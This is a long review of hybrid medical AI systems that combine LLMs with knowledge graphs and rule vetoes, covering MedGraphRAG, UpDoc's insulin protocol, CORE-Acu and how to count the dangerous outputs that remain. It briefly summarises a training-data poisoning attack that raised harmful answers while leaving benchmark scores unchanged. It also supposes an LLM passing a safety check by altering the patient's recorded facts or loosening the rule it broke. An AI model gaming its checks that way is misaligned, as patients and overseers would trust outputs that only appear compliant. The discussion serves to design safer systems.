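In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up material relevant to a question, usually passages of text, and adds it to the prompt. With a knowledge graph, the software can also follow links, for example from metformin to the kidneys that clear it, and from there to the patient's kidney disease.

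*Medical Graph RAG* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, MedGraphRAG. An LLM extracts medical terms from patient records and writes down how they are related. Software then links each term to similar ones in medical papers and textbooks, and links those to definitions in UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. The system also labels each small graph of related terms with tags such as symptoms and medication, and groups similar graphs under broader tags.

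When a user asks a question, the software works down from the broad tags to the best-matching graph and retrieves the 60 most relevant terms with their neighbours. The LLM drafts an answer from these, then revises it several times as the software moves back up and supplies summaries of the broader groups.

Across nine sets of medical questions, MedGraphRAG improved accuracy by an average of about 8% compared with the same LLMs without retrieval. It also improved fact-checking by nearly 10%. The gains were larger for smaller models.

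MedGraphRAG can still give advice that contradicts its sources. An LLM wrote many of the links, and the software connects terms to references by the similarity of their descriptions, so a link can be wrong or point to the wrong source. Even if the software retrieves the correct warning, the LLM's answer may not follow it.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on having a graph. In Abdullah and colleagues' test, document retrieval beat a version of Mistral-7B that used a fixed knowledge graph, 78.3% to 72.4% on the graph-based score. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, a comparison from September 2026, favours combining a graph with document retrieval when completeness and grounding in sources matter most, but concludes that well-tuned document retrieval may be enough if speed or easy maintenance matters more. The combined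 system handled 12 of 14 life-threatening cases correctly. It missed two classic warning signs that a developer could put on a written list: a hot, swollen, painful leg, which suggests a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm.

### Do results improve as the rules gain power?

In a February 2026 preprint reviewing 21 studies, Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that knowledge works best when it can veto an output. Fourteen of the studies compared a hybrid with a baseline. The median gain was 9% for structured output, 16% for rule-guided generation, 26% for knowledge retrieval and 40% for iterative validation. These medians are poor evidence for the conclusion, though it may be true.

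Part of the problem is that the gains are percentages of each study's baseline, which do not show how many errors a hybrid prevented. A hybrid for diagnosing sleep disorders raised accuracy from 82.6% to 99.5%, a gain of 20%, and eliminated 97% of the errors. According to the review, MedGraphRAG raised scores on examination questions from 69.2% to 81.2%, a similar gain of 17%, but this eliminated only 39% of the errors. Other studies in the review measured *F*<sub>1</sub> or adherence to a guideline, which should not be combined with accuracy in a single median.

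The tasks differ too, because developers can build a veto only where someone can write the rules, as for cancer staging or sleep disorders with formal criteria. Performance on such tasks may be easier to improve. Gorenshtein and colleagues note that the gains often come from tightly specified tasks.

The medians also rest on very few studies. The 40% appears to be the median of gains of 5%, 20%, 59% and 61%. The review also lists a liver disease system with a gain of 15% among the systems that check and retry, but this calculation apparently omits it. Including it would lower the median to 20%, below the figure for retrieval. The review also discusses the study with the 5% gain as an example of retrieval. Moving that study to the retrieval group, without adding the liver disease system, would raise the median to 59%.

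Some of the review's figures contradict each other:

- The text gives 125.6% as the largest gain, for a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency. But it also reports that this system's *F*<sub>1</sub> rose from 0.27 to 0.88, which is a gain of 226%, as the table states.
- The smallest gain is 3.1% in the text, but the same study's gain is 13% in the table.
- The text rates all 21 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of how they analysed their results. The table rates only six at high risk.

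Whichever rating is right, only nine of the studies tested their system on independent data. The review also appears to have used a favourable result for MedGraphRAG. The 17% gain it cites is over GraphRAG, an earlier graph-based method, on one set of questions, but Wu, Zhu and colleagues report an average gain over GraphRAG of about 5% on medical questions.

Comparing designs on the same task with the same LLM is more informative. In Abdullah and colleagues' table, document retrieval slightly outperformed the rule checker on the graph-based score, but the rule checker led by eight points when its own rules were used for scoring, so the ranking depends on the scoring method. The rule checker's 82.4% is surprisingly low for a system scored by its own rules. Presumably the system released its last attempt even when every retry had failed. If it had withheld those answers, every answer it released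 would have passed.

This supports a veto better than the medians do. A program that checks each output against a set of rules will withhold every output that breaks one, provided its input is correct. The review does not show how many dangerous errors break a written rule.

### Whether stronger models make hybrids unnecessary

A sceptic would say that hybrids helped because the models were weak. Several of the studies tested older models. GPT-4 variants were the most common LLMs in the review, and the baseline for the sleep disorder system was GPT-3.5. Wu, Zhu and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 is also the newest large model in the August 2026 study by Abdullah and colleagues. MedGraphRAG's gains were smaller for larger models. The models InclusionMed tested in late 2026 score close to the maximum on several sets of exam questions, so retrieval can improve those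 scores only slightly.

Handschuh and colleagues come closest to a current test, although they used synthetic protocols and their own rule engine, and took most of their measurements on one family of models. Several of their results support the sceptic. With up to 48 questions, the LLM with rules in its prompt was not measurably worse than the hybrid. On an easy review of five documents, the LLM alone was right in all 12 runs, at less than half the cost and in a third of the time. In another test, a small open model extracted 60% of values correctly by itself but only 45% in the hybrid, because a strict rule about quoting the source rejected correct values.

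But even 60 correct runs out of 60 cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 5%, which would mean nearly 500 broken rules at a hospital with 10,000 such orders a year. A stronger model would probably do better, but someone would have to test it on thousands of cases to show this, and test again whenever the supplier changed the model.

Hospitals may also have good reasons not to use the strongest model, such as keeping patient records on their own computers. In Handschuh and colleagues' tests of six local models with up to 70 billion weights, none was good enough alone, but one with 9 billion weights was good enough for the hybrid.

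Stronger models have therefore weakened the case for adding knowledge just to raise average accuracy, but they have had less effect on the case for using explicit rules to check for a few dangerous errors. Nobody seems to have compared all these designs on real patients' records using a leading LLM from 2026, so it is largely unknown how much explicit knowledge still helps in medicine.

### Making the choice

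The choice should depend first on how severe an error would be. If an expert can write the rule and breaking it once could kill a patient, the system should check outputs against the rule and be able to reject those that break it. Training, prompts and retrieval can reduce how often the check rejects an output, but they cannot replace it. For a minor error, such as using an outdated name for a disease, a sentence in the prompt may be enough.

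Many medical judgements, such as when to refer a patient who looks sicker than their test results suggest, cannot be written as a simple comparison like "block metformin if eGFR is below 30". For these, retrieval can give the LLM relevant guidance, and a clinician has to decide whether the LLM applied it sensibly.

Delay also limits the choice. The review reports about 70 seconds per question for MedGraphRAG and between 2 and 88 seconds for systems that check and retry. A pharmacist who reviews orders in batches could accept such delays, but a doctor waiting at the order screen would not. Most of the delay comes from asking an LLM to write its answer again, which a system can avoid by referring the order to a person after the first failed check. Checking the rule itself is rarely slow, since comparing an eGFR with 30 takes almost no time.

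Gorenshtein and colleagues suggest reserving resource-intensive checks for high-risk cases. This is sensible if a simple fact, such as the name of the drug, identifies those cases. If a learned model has to identify them, it may miss a dangerous case, which would then skip those checks.

The upkeep of medical knowledge is easy to underestimate. One group in the review needed 18 months of expert work to write its cancer staging rules, and someone has to maintain such rules for as long as the system is in use. Knowledge used in training is even harder to keep current. When the FDA replaced blood creatinine with eGFR in its metformin warnings, a hospital with the old rule in a program or a prompt could have changed the rule and rerun its tests. If the hospital had trained the rule into a network, it would have had to retrain the network using past orders in which doctors had followed the old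 advice.

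## Rules that make the decision or can reject it

When a kidney-function limit must hold every time, developers can use two designs that are stronger than putting the rule in the prompt. In the first, fixed rules make the decision, and the learned model is used only to talk to the patient or extract facts from text. In the second, the model proposes a treatment and a program can reject it.

### An insulin protocol with a conversational front end

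People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin usually begin with a low dose and raise it in steps until their blood glucose reaches a target range. The steps can follow a written protocol, but someone has to collect the readings and work out each new dose between appointments. UpDoc, the insulin software that the FDA cleared in December 2025, does both.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients, and a cloud program that contains a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service". Together they work as follows:

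1. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. The clinician also sets safety protocols for high or low glucose and related symptoms.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing or in conversation. The app can also receive readings directly from a glucose meter or sensor.
3. The cloud program calculates the next dose from these data and the clinician's settings.
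4. The patient receives the new dose or, if necessary, an instruction to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical attention.

The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes further limits. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, the software can change a dose by at most 20% at a time. A patient on 20 units could therefore go no higher than 24 in one step, even if the software recorded a glucose reading of 150 as 510. But with some insulins the dose can rise as often as every three days, so four increases of 20% would double it in less than two weeks. The limit makes one wrong reading less dangerous, but if the same error recurs, only the clinician's maximum dose stops the rise.

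If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's protocol does not cover, the software locks. It gives no new dose and tells the patient to seek medical attention, without trying to interpret the symptom. This is a sensible way to handle the unexpected, provided that the software has recorded the symptom. A patient who says she feels "a bit shaky" may have low blood glucose, and the lock cannot protect her if the software does not record this as a symptom.

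### What UpDoc tested

For its 510(k) submission, UpDoc compared its product with Hygieia's d-Nav, which also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. Both products limit how much a dose can change and need a clinician to set them up. The most visible difference is that d-Nav users type in their data, while UpDoc users can also speak or chat.

UpDoc tested its software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. Its summary reports that "No clinical testing was performed." FDA judged the usability studies adequate, but its decision summary does not give the number of participants or how many errors they made. Neither document reports how often the Conversation Service records a wrong glucose value or misses a symptom.

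That is the most important gap in the public record. If the calculator works properly and the clinician's settings are right, a wrong dose has to come from wrong data, and conversation is the new way for wrong data to get in. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) also argues that the main risk is now an LLM that extracts the wrong facts or sends them to the wrong place, rather than one that invents an insulin dose. The regulation FDA applied, titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", predates LLMs and sets no detailed controls for conversational software, so it does not address this risk.

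FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that UpDoc may make without a new submission. These include raising the highest dose that clinicians can configure, redefining which symptoms the system recognises, translating the app into Spanish or Mandarin, and adding new ways to enter data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Data from a new source must exactly match manually entered values.

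A test can support the last requirement but not prove it. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 spoken readings without a mistake would still be compatible with an error rate of 3 in 1,000. The plan's permitted changes do not include replacing the language model, so UpDoc would have to assess whether switching models needed a new submission.

### UpDoc's claims and the earlier Stanford trial

In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance, $18 million in funding and first deployments at American health systems. It made broader claims than the FDA documents support:

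| UpDoc's announcement | FDA documents from December 2025 |
|---|---|
| First cleared medical software that uses patient-facing LLMs | Name a Conversation Service but no LLM |
| Agents that complete clinical tasks autonomously | Insulin instructions calculated from the clinician's settings |
| Adjusts medications, facilitates laboratory orders, coordinates care | Cover insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes |
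| Follows a "landmark clinical trial" at Stanford | No clinical testing for the submission |

The announcement is more modest in places. In its example of a patient whose glucose has drifted out of range, the software adjusts insulin "within physician-approved parameters", which agrees with the FDA documents. Innolitics, writing on the day of the announcement, could not tell whether the company was describing the product cleared in December or a newer one with more functions. If there is a newer one, its clearance may cover more.

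The Stanford study was a randomised trial of voice-based conversational AI for managing prescriptions of basal (long-acting) insulin. It ran from March 2021 to December 2022, and *JAMA Network Open* published the results in December 2023. According to Innolitics, the first public reports that UpDoc used LLMs, including GPT-4, came in January 2024. The trial therefore provides evidence about delivering an insulin protocol to real patients by voice, but not about how accurately a current LLM records what patients say. A hospital considering UpDoc should ask for that evidence separately.

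### Expert systems that decide from extracted facts

An LLM can also extract facts from documents for a rule-based program to use. In *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports*, Prenosil and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 extract candidate facts, covering 26 items per report, from 206 consecutive PET/CT scan reports on men with prostate cancer. An expert system then checked the facts against medical rules and used them to determine whether the patient qualified for a study, whether the cancer had come back, and what his level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) was.

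| | Study inclusion (*F*<sub>1</sub>) | Recurrence (*F*<sub>1</sub>) | PSA values correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.63 | 0.95 | 96.6% |
| Physicians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 98.1% |
| GPT-4 with expert system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The largest gain was in study inclusion, probably because inclusion depends on applying several criteria together, which a rule does the same way every time. GPT-4 alone was already good at finding a single value such as the PSA.

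The study used real patient records, which makes it more convincing than one with invented cases. But no treatment depended on the answers, the reports were all of one kind, and even with no errors in 206 reports, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. The evidence for the system's privacy check is much weaker. Gorenshtein and colleagues write that it blocked 100% of attempts to reveal patients' identities, but this means it caught the two reports they had planted with identifying details. A filter that missed half of such reports would have a one-in-four chance of catching both.

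ProCDS, a system for diagnosing obstructive sleep apnoea, combines an LLM with a Prolog engine (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Prolog-Driven Rule-Based Diagnostics with Large Language Models for Precise Clinical Decision Support*). Prolog is a programming language made up of facts and if-then rules, and the engine works out what follows from the rules and the patient's facts. ProCDS is the sleep disorder system in the review that was 99.5% accurate, against 82.6% for GPT-3.5, when tested on existing data from real patients. But according to Gorenshtein and colleagues, ProCDS ran on a different model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

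Tan and colleagues explain that when the Prolog engine reports a problem, ProCDS can refine the rules as well as the facts. This helps if the LLM has mistranslated a guideline. But an LLM that can change rules might also remove the condition that made a case fail. If the weakened rule were reused, the engine would apply it to later patients too.

In *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis* (Kim and Wang, 2025), an LLM translates a diagnostic manual into a logic program, which experts can inspect and correct before an engine applies it to patients. Checking the rules first is safer when a wrong rule could harm someone, because a hospital can approve a rule once and then test it, which it couldn't do if the rule might change during a consultation.

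### The generate, check and retry loop

Fixed rules can make the whole decision only when the task is narrow. Nobody could write a protocol that gave a complete treatment plan for every patient on a general ward, but experts can list some things that no plan may contain. The learned model can then write the plan, and a program can check it against that list.

Suppose a doctor asks for a treatment plan for the patient with an eGFR of 27, whose diabetes has got worse. The system has one rule for metformin and another for sitagliptin, a diabetes drug whose dose should not exceed 25 mg a day when the eGFR is below 30. It works as follows:

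1. **Fix the facts.** Before the LLM writes anything, the program takes the eGFR and its date from the laboratory database.
2. **Generate.** The LLM drafts a plan.
3. **Extract the claims.** Another program turns each drug order in the draft into separate fields for the drug, the dose and the frequency.
4. **Check.** The program compares these fields and the patient's facts with every relevant rule.
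5. **Return the errors.** If the draft breaks a rule, the program sends the LLM the rule and the facts that triggered it, and asks it to change only the faulty order.
6. **Retry.** The LLM writes a new draft, which goes through the same extraction and check.
7. **Abstain.** After a set number of failed drafts, the system withholds the plan and refers the case to a person, with a list of the rules that the drafts broke.

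With a limit of three drafts, the exchange might go like this:

| Draft | Drug order | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metformin 500 mg twice a day | Rejected: eGFR is 27, and metformin requires at least 30 |
| 2 | Sitagliptin 100 mg once a day | Rejected: the limit is 25 mg a day when the eGFR is below 30 |
| 3 | Sitagliptin 25 mg once a day | Passed |

The second draft shows how much depends on the list of rules. If the developers had written only the metformin rule, the system would have released a plan with four times the recommended dose of sitagliptin. The doctor might also have trusted that plan more because it had passed a safety check.

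The facts about the patient should come from outside the loop of drafting and checking, and stay the same in every round. If the LLM could restate the patient's kidney function in each draft, it could satisfy the check by changing the eGFR instead of the drug.

For the check to be a real veto, a system that cannot find an acceptable plan should show none. If it shows a failed draft with a warning attached, a busy doctor may overlook the warning.

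### CORE-Acu and its zero violations

The clearest published example of the loop comes from acupuncture. In *CORE-Acu*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open LLM, to choose needle points for a patient's symptoms. They also built a knowledge graph with more than 1,200 prohibitions from classical texts and modern guidelines. One is against needling Hegu, a point on the hand, during pregnancy, because it is traditionally associated with contractions of the womb.

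The program extracts the patient's conditions once, at the start. If a draft contains a forbidden point or combination, the LLM receives the conflict from the graph and tries again. After five failed attempts, the system withholds the prescription and asks a person to confirm what to do.

The team tested it on 1,000 de-identified cases excluded from training. These were existing records, so nobody received the recommended treatment.

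| System | Prescriptions that broke a rule in the graph |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 30.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical LLM | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Qwen-Max | 4.1% |
| CORE-Acu without the check | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 2.0% |
| CORE-Acu with the check | 0% |

The zero-violation result is much less impressive than it looks, because the same graph both checked and scored the prescriptions. A system that releases only prescriptions that pass a check will score zero violations on that check, unless the software is faulty. GPT-4o would also have scored zero behind the same check. Every medical term in the test cases was also in the graph, which will not always be true in a clinic.

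Training reduced violations from 30.0% to 4.0%, which would still leave 40 forbidden prescriptions in every 1,000. The check caught 40 violations, and the LLM corrected all of them within five attempts, so the system never had to refer a case to a person. GLM-4.6, a general LLM with no special training in acupuncture, broke the rules half as often as the trained model did without its check.

Following the rules did not necessarily make the prescriptions better. Three experienced practitioners reviewed four complex cases and gave GPT-4o 10 out of 10 for its choice of acupuncture points, compared with 8 for CORE-Acu, although they rated CORE-Acu's reasoning much higher. Four cases are too few to rank the systems. When GPT-5.2 graded all 1,000 cases, GLM-4.6 also scored higher than CORE-Acu on point selection (9.04 against 8.16).

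Xu and colleagues give an example of an error that a list of prohibitions would often miss. The names of the acupuncture points Taixi and Taiyuan differ by one Chinese character, but Taixi is on the ankle and Taiyuan is on the wrist. If the LLM writes the wrong one and no rule forbids it for that patient, the prescription passes. Many prohibitions in the graph also come from tradition, so following them does not necessarily prevent a known injury.

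### Screening for false medical claims

A screen for free text has to be much broader than one for drug orders, because free text can contain almost any claim, while a drug order has a few fields that a program can check. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) built a free-text screen to catch deliberately planted errors.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an attack that replaced 0.001% of an LLM's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them then rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard tests did not change, so a hospital that checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

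The screen compares medical claims in the LLM's output with relations in a biomedical knowledge graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. At those rates, for every 100 harmful outputs, the screen would miss about eight and flag about 21 harmless ones. The researchers tested it on text from LLMs, not on patients or their records.

This is a useful filter but far from a guarantee. The metformin check only has to recognise one drug and compare one number. A screen for free text has to identify what each sentence claims, match its terms to the graph, and handle claims about relations that the graph doesn't contain. Rejecting all such claims would block correct advice about a new drug, while accepting them would let through any falsehood that the graph does not contradict.

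As with sepsis alerts, most flags would be false if harmful answers were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the screen flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only about one flagged answer in 100 would be harmful.

Even rules for specific treatments do not always eliminate violations. Domingues (2026), in *From engineering principles to healthcare practice*, added rule-based guardrails to models for cancer and intensive care and tested them on two large databases of patient records. Contraindicated recommendations fell from 18% to 6% of the total, which is a 67% reduction, not the 78% stated in the abstract. A strict veto should have reduced violations of its own rules to zero, so either the scoring covered contraindications that the guardrails did not, or the guardrails could not always block a recommendation. A buyer should ask which, because the first problem requires more rules and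 the second requires a different design.

### Delay, cost and expert work

Gorenshtein and colleagues give a range of 2 to 88 seconds for systems that check and retry. In their text, they attribute the whole range to Prenosil and colleagues' system, but their table lists the 88 seconds for an eye-disease system tested on 20 cases. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes what appears to be the same system, used to detect keratoconus (a thinning of the cornea), with a running time of about 95 seconds and no mention of retries. The 88-second figure is therefore a poor guide to how much time a retry loop adds.

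Developers can estimate the added time from their own model's failure rate. If each draft has a probability *f* of failing the check, independently of earlier drafts, and the system allows up to *T* drafts, the average number it needs is

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{T-1} = \frac{1-f^T}{1-f}$$

With a limit of five drafts, the average is 1.04 drafts at CORE-Acu's failure rate of 4% and 1.43 at the untrained model's rate of 30%. If a draft takes ten seconds, retries would add an average of less than half a second at the lower rate and about four seconds at the higher one. But a doctor whose case failed every time would wait 50 seconds and then receive no plan. Failures are also unlikely to be independent, since an LLM that makes an error about a patient once will often repeat it, and difficult cases would take the longest.

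The largest increase in running costs in the review is a hundredfold. Gorenshtein and colleagues attribute it to the system in *NSSC* (García-Barragán, Sakor and colleagues, 2024), which finds medical terms in cancer patients' notes and links them to standard concepts. Whether a hospital can afford such an increase depends on the starting price. Penda Health's assistant in Kenya cost four cents per patient, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to $4. That could be acceptable for selecting a few hundred patients for a study, but a hospital that checked 1,000 orders a day would pay $4,000 daily. Developers can avoid most of this expense by not using an LLM for the check itself.

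Expert time may cost more than computing. Gorenshtein and colleagues report that the cancer staging rules in Prenosil and colleagues' system took 18 months to write. An LLM could shorten this by drafting the rules, as Kim and Wang propose, but experts would still have to read every one. UpDoc avoids much of the work by covering a single treatment and having each patient's clinician fill in the settings. That also moves some of the risk to the clinician, since the software will follow a setting even if it is wrong.

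### What exactly the check guarantees

A veto has a precise guarantee, which developers can write as a condition for releasing an output:

$$V(\hat{F}, \hat{A}, R) = \varnothing$$

Here *F̂* stands for the patient's facts as the system extracted them, *Â* for the actions it extracted from the draft, *R* for the written rules, and *V* for the list of violations. The system releases the draft only if *V* is empty. If the software works correctly, every released output complies with the written rules on the facts as extracted. This holds for any patient and any LLM, regardless of how many cases the developers have tested.

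The guarantee does not cover the patient's true condition, dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, or parts of the plan that the program failed to extract. For example, if the plan says "continue her usual tablets" and one of them is metformin, the program may find no drug name to check. If the rules only forbid things, the guarantee also does not cover treatment that the plan omits.

Developers can also use rules to check the extracted facts. *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system* (2026), a single-case study of chronic eye disease, describes a rule layer that accepts, flags or rejects each field an LLM extracts. Such a layer would catch an impossible eGFR of 720 but not a 27 extracted as 72, because both values are plausible.

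Fewer dangerous orders get through if the LLM and the check get their facts by separate routes. Suppose the system misreads the eGFR for 1% of patients with failing kidneys, and an LLM with the right value still drafts metformin for 4% of all such patients. With separate routes, a dangerous order gets through only when both the LLM and the check go wrong, which happens for 0.01 × 0.04, or one patient in 2,500. If both use the same misread value, the LLM's input no longer rules out metformin. If the LLM then drafts it for half of these patients, the rate is 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200.

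A fixed protocol such as UpDoc's depends even more on the recorded facts, because it has no separate proposal to compare them with. Its dose limits make a single error less harmful, but a misheard reading can still make the calculated dose wrong.

The claims in a safety case should be precise. A developer with a working veto can claim that the system never releases a new metformin order for a patient whose recorded eGFR is below 30. To claim that patients with failing kidneys do not get metformin, the developer also has to measure how often the recorded eGFR is wrong, missing or out of date.

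## Testing a hybrid system and keeping it safe in use

A wrong eGFR triggers no alarm, because the metformin rule works normally on whatever number it receives. Some other failures of a hybrid system also trigger no alarm, while a few overwhelm staff with warnings. Testers need to know what each kind of failure looks like, because a test that detects one may miss another.

### Wrong facts that pass every check

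In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an LLM proposes facts from a text, a gate filters them, and a logic program derives the answer. They acknowledge that the LLM can misread a clinical note even when all the later reasoning passes verification.

Their results on 1,100 medical calculations suggest how often this happens. The LLM extracted the patient's values twice, and the system answered only if the two extractions agreed and the values had acceptable types and units. With Seed as the LLM, the system answered 78% of the questions, and 7.1% of those answers were wrong. With DeepSeek, it answered 67%, and 4.8% of those answers were wrong. The benchmark uses verified calculators, so most of these errors probably came from the extraction.

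Having an LLM read a document twice helps catch only errors that differ between readings. Suppose it misreads 4% of letters at random and another 1% in the same way every time, perhaps because a smudged 2 looks like a 7. Two random errors rarely produce the same wrong number, so comparing two readings exposes nearly all of them, but no number of repeat readings will expose the consistent 1%.

In a test on questions about legal contracts, Li and colleagues also had an LLM recheck each fact against its source. With DeepSeek, the recheck withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which two readings had agreed, along with 51 correct answers. With Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one.

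Sometimes the system reads the words correctly but cannot match them to a medical concept. Seven of the 21 studies that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed reported this problem, and one system failed to recognise "liver gunk". In six studies, the symbolic component did not catch false statements by the LLM, such as the claim that exercise causes sepsis.

Staff see nothing unusual when any of this happens. To find the error, someone has to compare the extracted fact with the original document or with a separate source such as the laboratory's database.

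### Missing, outdated and conflicting rules

If no rule covers a danger, the check finds no violation, and the order looks the same on screen as a safe one. A better design would display "no rule applied" separately from "passed". Otherwise, a doctor who prescribes a drug released last month may assume the system has checked it.

Outdated knowledge was the most commonly reported problem in the review, appearing in eight studies, but that count does not show how many patients it affected. An outdated rule is easy to notice if it is stricter than current guidance, because doctors who follow the new guideline keep triggering its warnings. If the rule is more lenient, nobody gets a warning, and the error may go unnoticed until a patient is harmed.

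Rules can also conflict when a patient has several diseases. Guidelines recommend blood thinners for most people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, but a bleeding stomach ulcer is a strong reason to withhold them. Suppose one rule rejects any plan without a blood thinner and another rejects any plan with one. Every draft then fails, and the system refers the case to a person. This is safe, but it would happen often in a hospital that treats many elderly patients. If the developers wrote only the first rule, the system would accept only plans with a blood thinner, and nothing on the screen would suggest a conflict.

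Developers can tell the program which rule takes priority, but that is a medical decision. Clinicians should make it and record their reasons.

### Blocked orders and ignored warnings

Strict checks also reject good outputs. In the medical calculations, Li and colleagues sent the withheld questions back to the same LLM without the checks. From the scores they report, it answered about 80% of them correctly. The error rate of about 20% was still higher than the 5% to 7% among answers that had passed, so the checks had picked out the harder questions. Li and colleagues recommend that such systems distinguish unchecked answers from checked ones, so that users don't trust both equally.

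To avoid blocking correct orders, a developer can show a warning and let the clinician override it. Hospitals have decades of experience with this from rule-based drug alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, such as warnings about drug interactions.

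Overriding an alert is sometimes the right decision. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found almost the same override rate for alerts about kidney function (78%) and about allergies (77%). But reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. The allergy rules evidently produced many useless warnings, while prescribers ignored kidney warnings they should have followed. A hospital therefore has to read a sample of overridden alerts before deciding whether to change the rule or ask why staff ignore it.

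### How many dangerous outputs remain

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all controls. The figures below are invented, but they show how the failures combine. Suppose an LLM drafts 10,000 treatment plans, of which 200 are dangerous:

1. The rules cover 80% of the dangerous plans, which is 160. No rule applies to the other 40.
2. The system extracts the relevant facts correctly in 95% of the 160, so it catches 152 and misses 8.
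3. In total, 48 dangerous plans get through.
4. The system also blocks 1% of the 9,800 safe plans, which gives 98 false alarms.

If *D* is the number of dangerous plans, *c* the share that the rules cover and *e* the share with correct extraction, the number that get through is

$$R = D(1 - c \cdot e)$$

The check reduces the share of dangerous plans from 2% of all drafts to about 0.5% of those released. About 61% of its 250 alarms are correct, which is far better than the sepsis alerts described earlier. The table shows what several improvements would achieve:

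| Improvement | Dangerous plans that get through | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 48 | |
| Halve extraction errors, from 5% to 2.5% | 44 | 4 |
| Eliminate extraction errors | 40 | 8 |
| Halve the gap in the rules, from 20% to 10% | 29 | 19 |
| Halve the LLM's dangerous drafts of every kind | 24 | 24 |
| Remove 100 dangerous drafts, all of a kind the rules cover | 43 | 5 |

With these figures, a safer LLM helps most, and adding rules helps almost as much. Perfect extraction prevents only eight dangerous plans because the rules don't cover most of those that get through. If the rules covered 99% of the dangers and extraction were right only 80% of the time, better extraction would matter far more.

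The last row shows a problem with training an LLM on the same rules that later check its output. The training halves the number of dangerous drafts, which looks excellent when the LLM is tested alone, but the check would have caught nearly all of the eliminated drafts anyway. The 40 plans that no rule covers remain as dangerous as before.

The calculation so far assumes that every alarm stops the plan. If the system only warns, and clinicians override 20% of the correct warnings, 78 dangerous plans get through instead of 48. Suppose the developers then add rules to cover 90% of the dangers, but the new rules are crude and raise false alarms from 98 to 300. If staff tired by the extra alarms now override 35% of the correct warnings, 89 dangerous plans get through, 11 more than before the rules were added.

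A real calculation should also weigh each error by its severity, because 40 unnecessary blood tests matter less than one fatal dose. Developers seldom know *c* with much confidence, and to estimate it they need examples of dangerous outputs from someone who has not seen the rules.

### When the system and the answer key share a guideline

An evaluation is circular if the system's knowledge and the correct answers come from the same source. The evaluation that found zero violations for CORE-Acu was circular because the same graph both checked and scored its prescriptions. A comparison with doctors can also be circular, but this is harder to spot.

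*Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026) tested a hybrid on 30 multiple-choice questions about acute cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and related diseases. Two LLMs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, each chose an answer. The system then checked both answers against a knowledge graph of the Tokyo Guidelines 2018, an international guideline on the disease, and selected one. The hybrid answered 29 of the 30 questions (96.7%) correctly. Ten general surgeons averaged 82.3%, ten gastroenterologists 78.7% and ten emergency physicians 71.0%.

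Three senior clinicians wrote the answer key using the Tokyo Guidelines, and the researchers compared every answer with the guideline's text. One of the three had also checked the system's rules. The software worked from the same guideline, while the doctors taking the test had no refresher on it and could not look anything up. Ekingen and Ucdal acknowledge that the system was aligned with the answer key and say that the results reflect adherence to the guideline, not general clinical superiority.

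That adherence is still useful. In 14 answers, doctors graded a moderate case as mild because they had applied the criteria incompletely, typically overlooking that the symptoms had lasted more than 72 hours or that the white cell count was above 18,000. A program can apply those thresholds every time, and the paper cites studies in which doctors followed the guideline in only 45% to 78% of cases. The result supports using software to remind doctors of the criteria, but it does not show that patients would do better, because the cases were invented.

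The study also cannot show how much the symbolic component contributed. The LLMs had the main criteria in their prompts and agreed on the correct answer to 27 questions, so the final selection could have made a difference to at most the other three. The system did reject two proposed answers that broke the guideline, including immediate surgery for an unstable patient. But Ekingen and Ucdal never ran the LLMs without the guideline, so how they would have scored without it is unknown.

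The one question the system got wrong concerned a 58-year-old man with moderate cholecystitis, diabetes, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. It recommended early surgery, while the experts wanted to drain the gallbladder first and operate later. The system measures a patient's other diseases with standard scores, which do not capture how a particular combination may raise the risk of surgery. A single guideline is least adequate for patients like him. The system's confidence was 0.72, compared with an average of 0.93 for its correct answers, but one error is far too little evidence to show that low confidence is a reliable warning.

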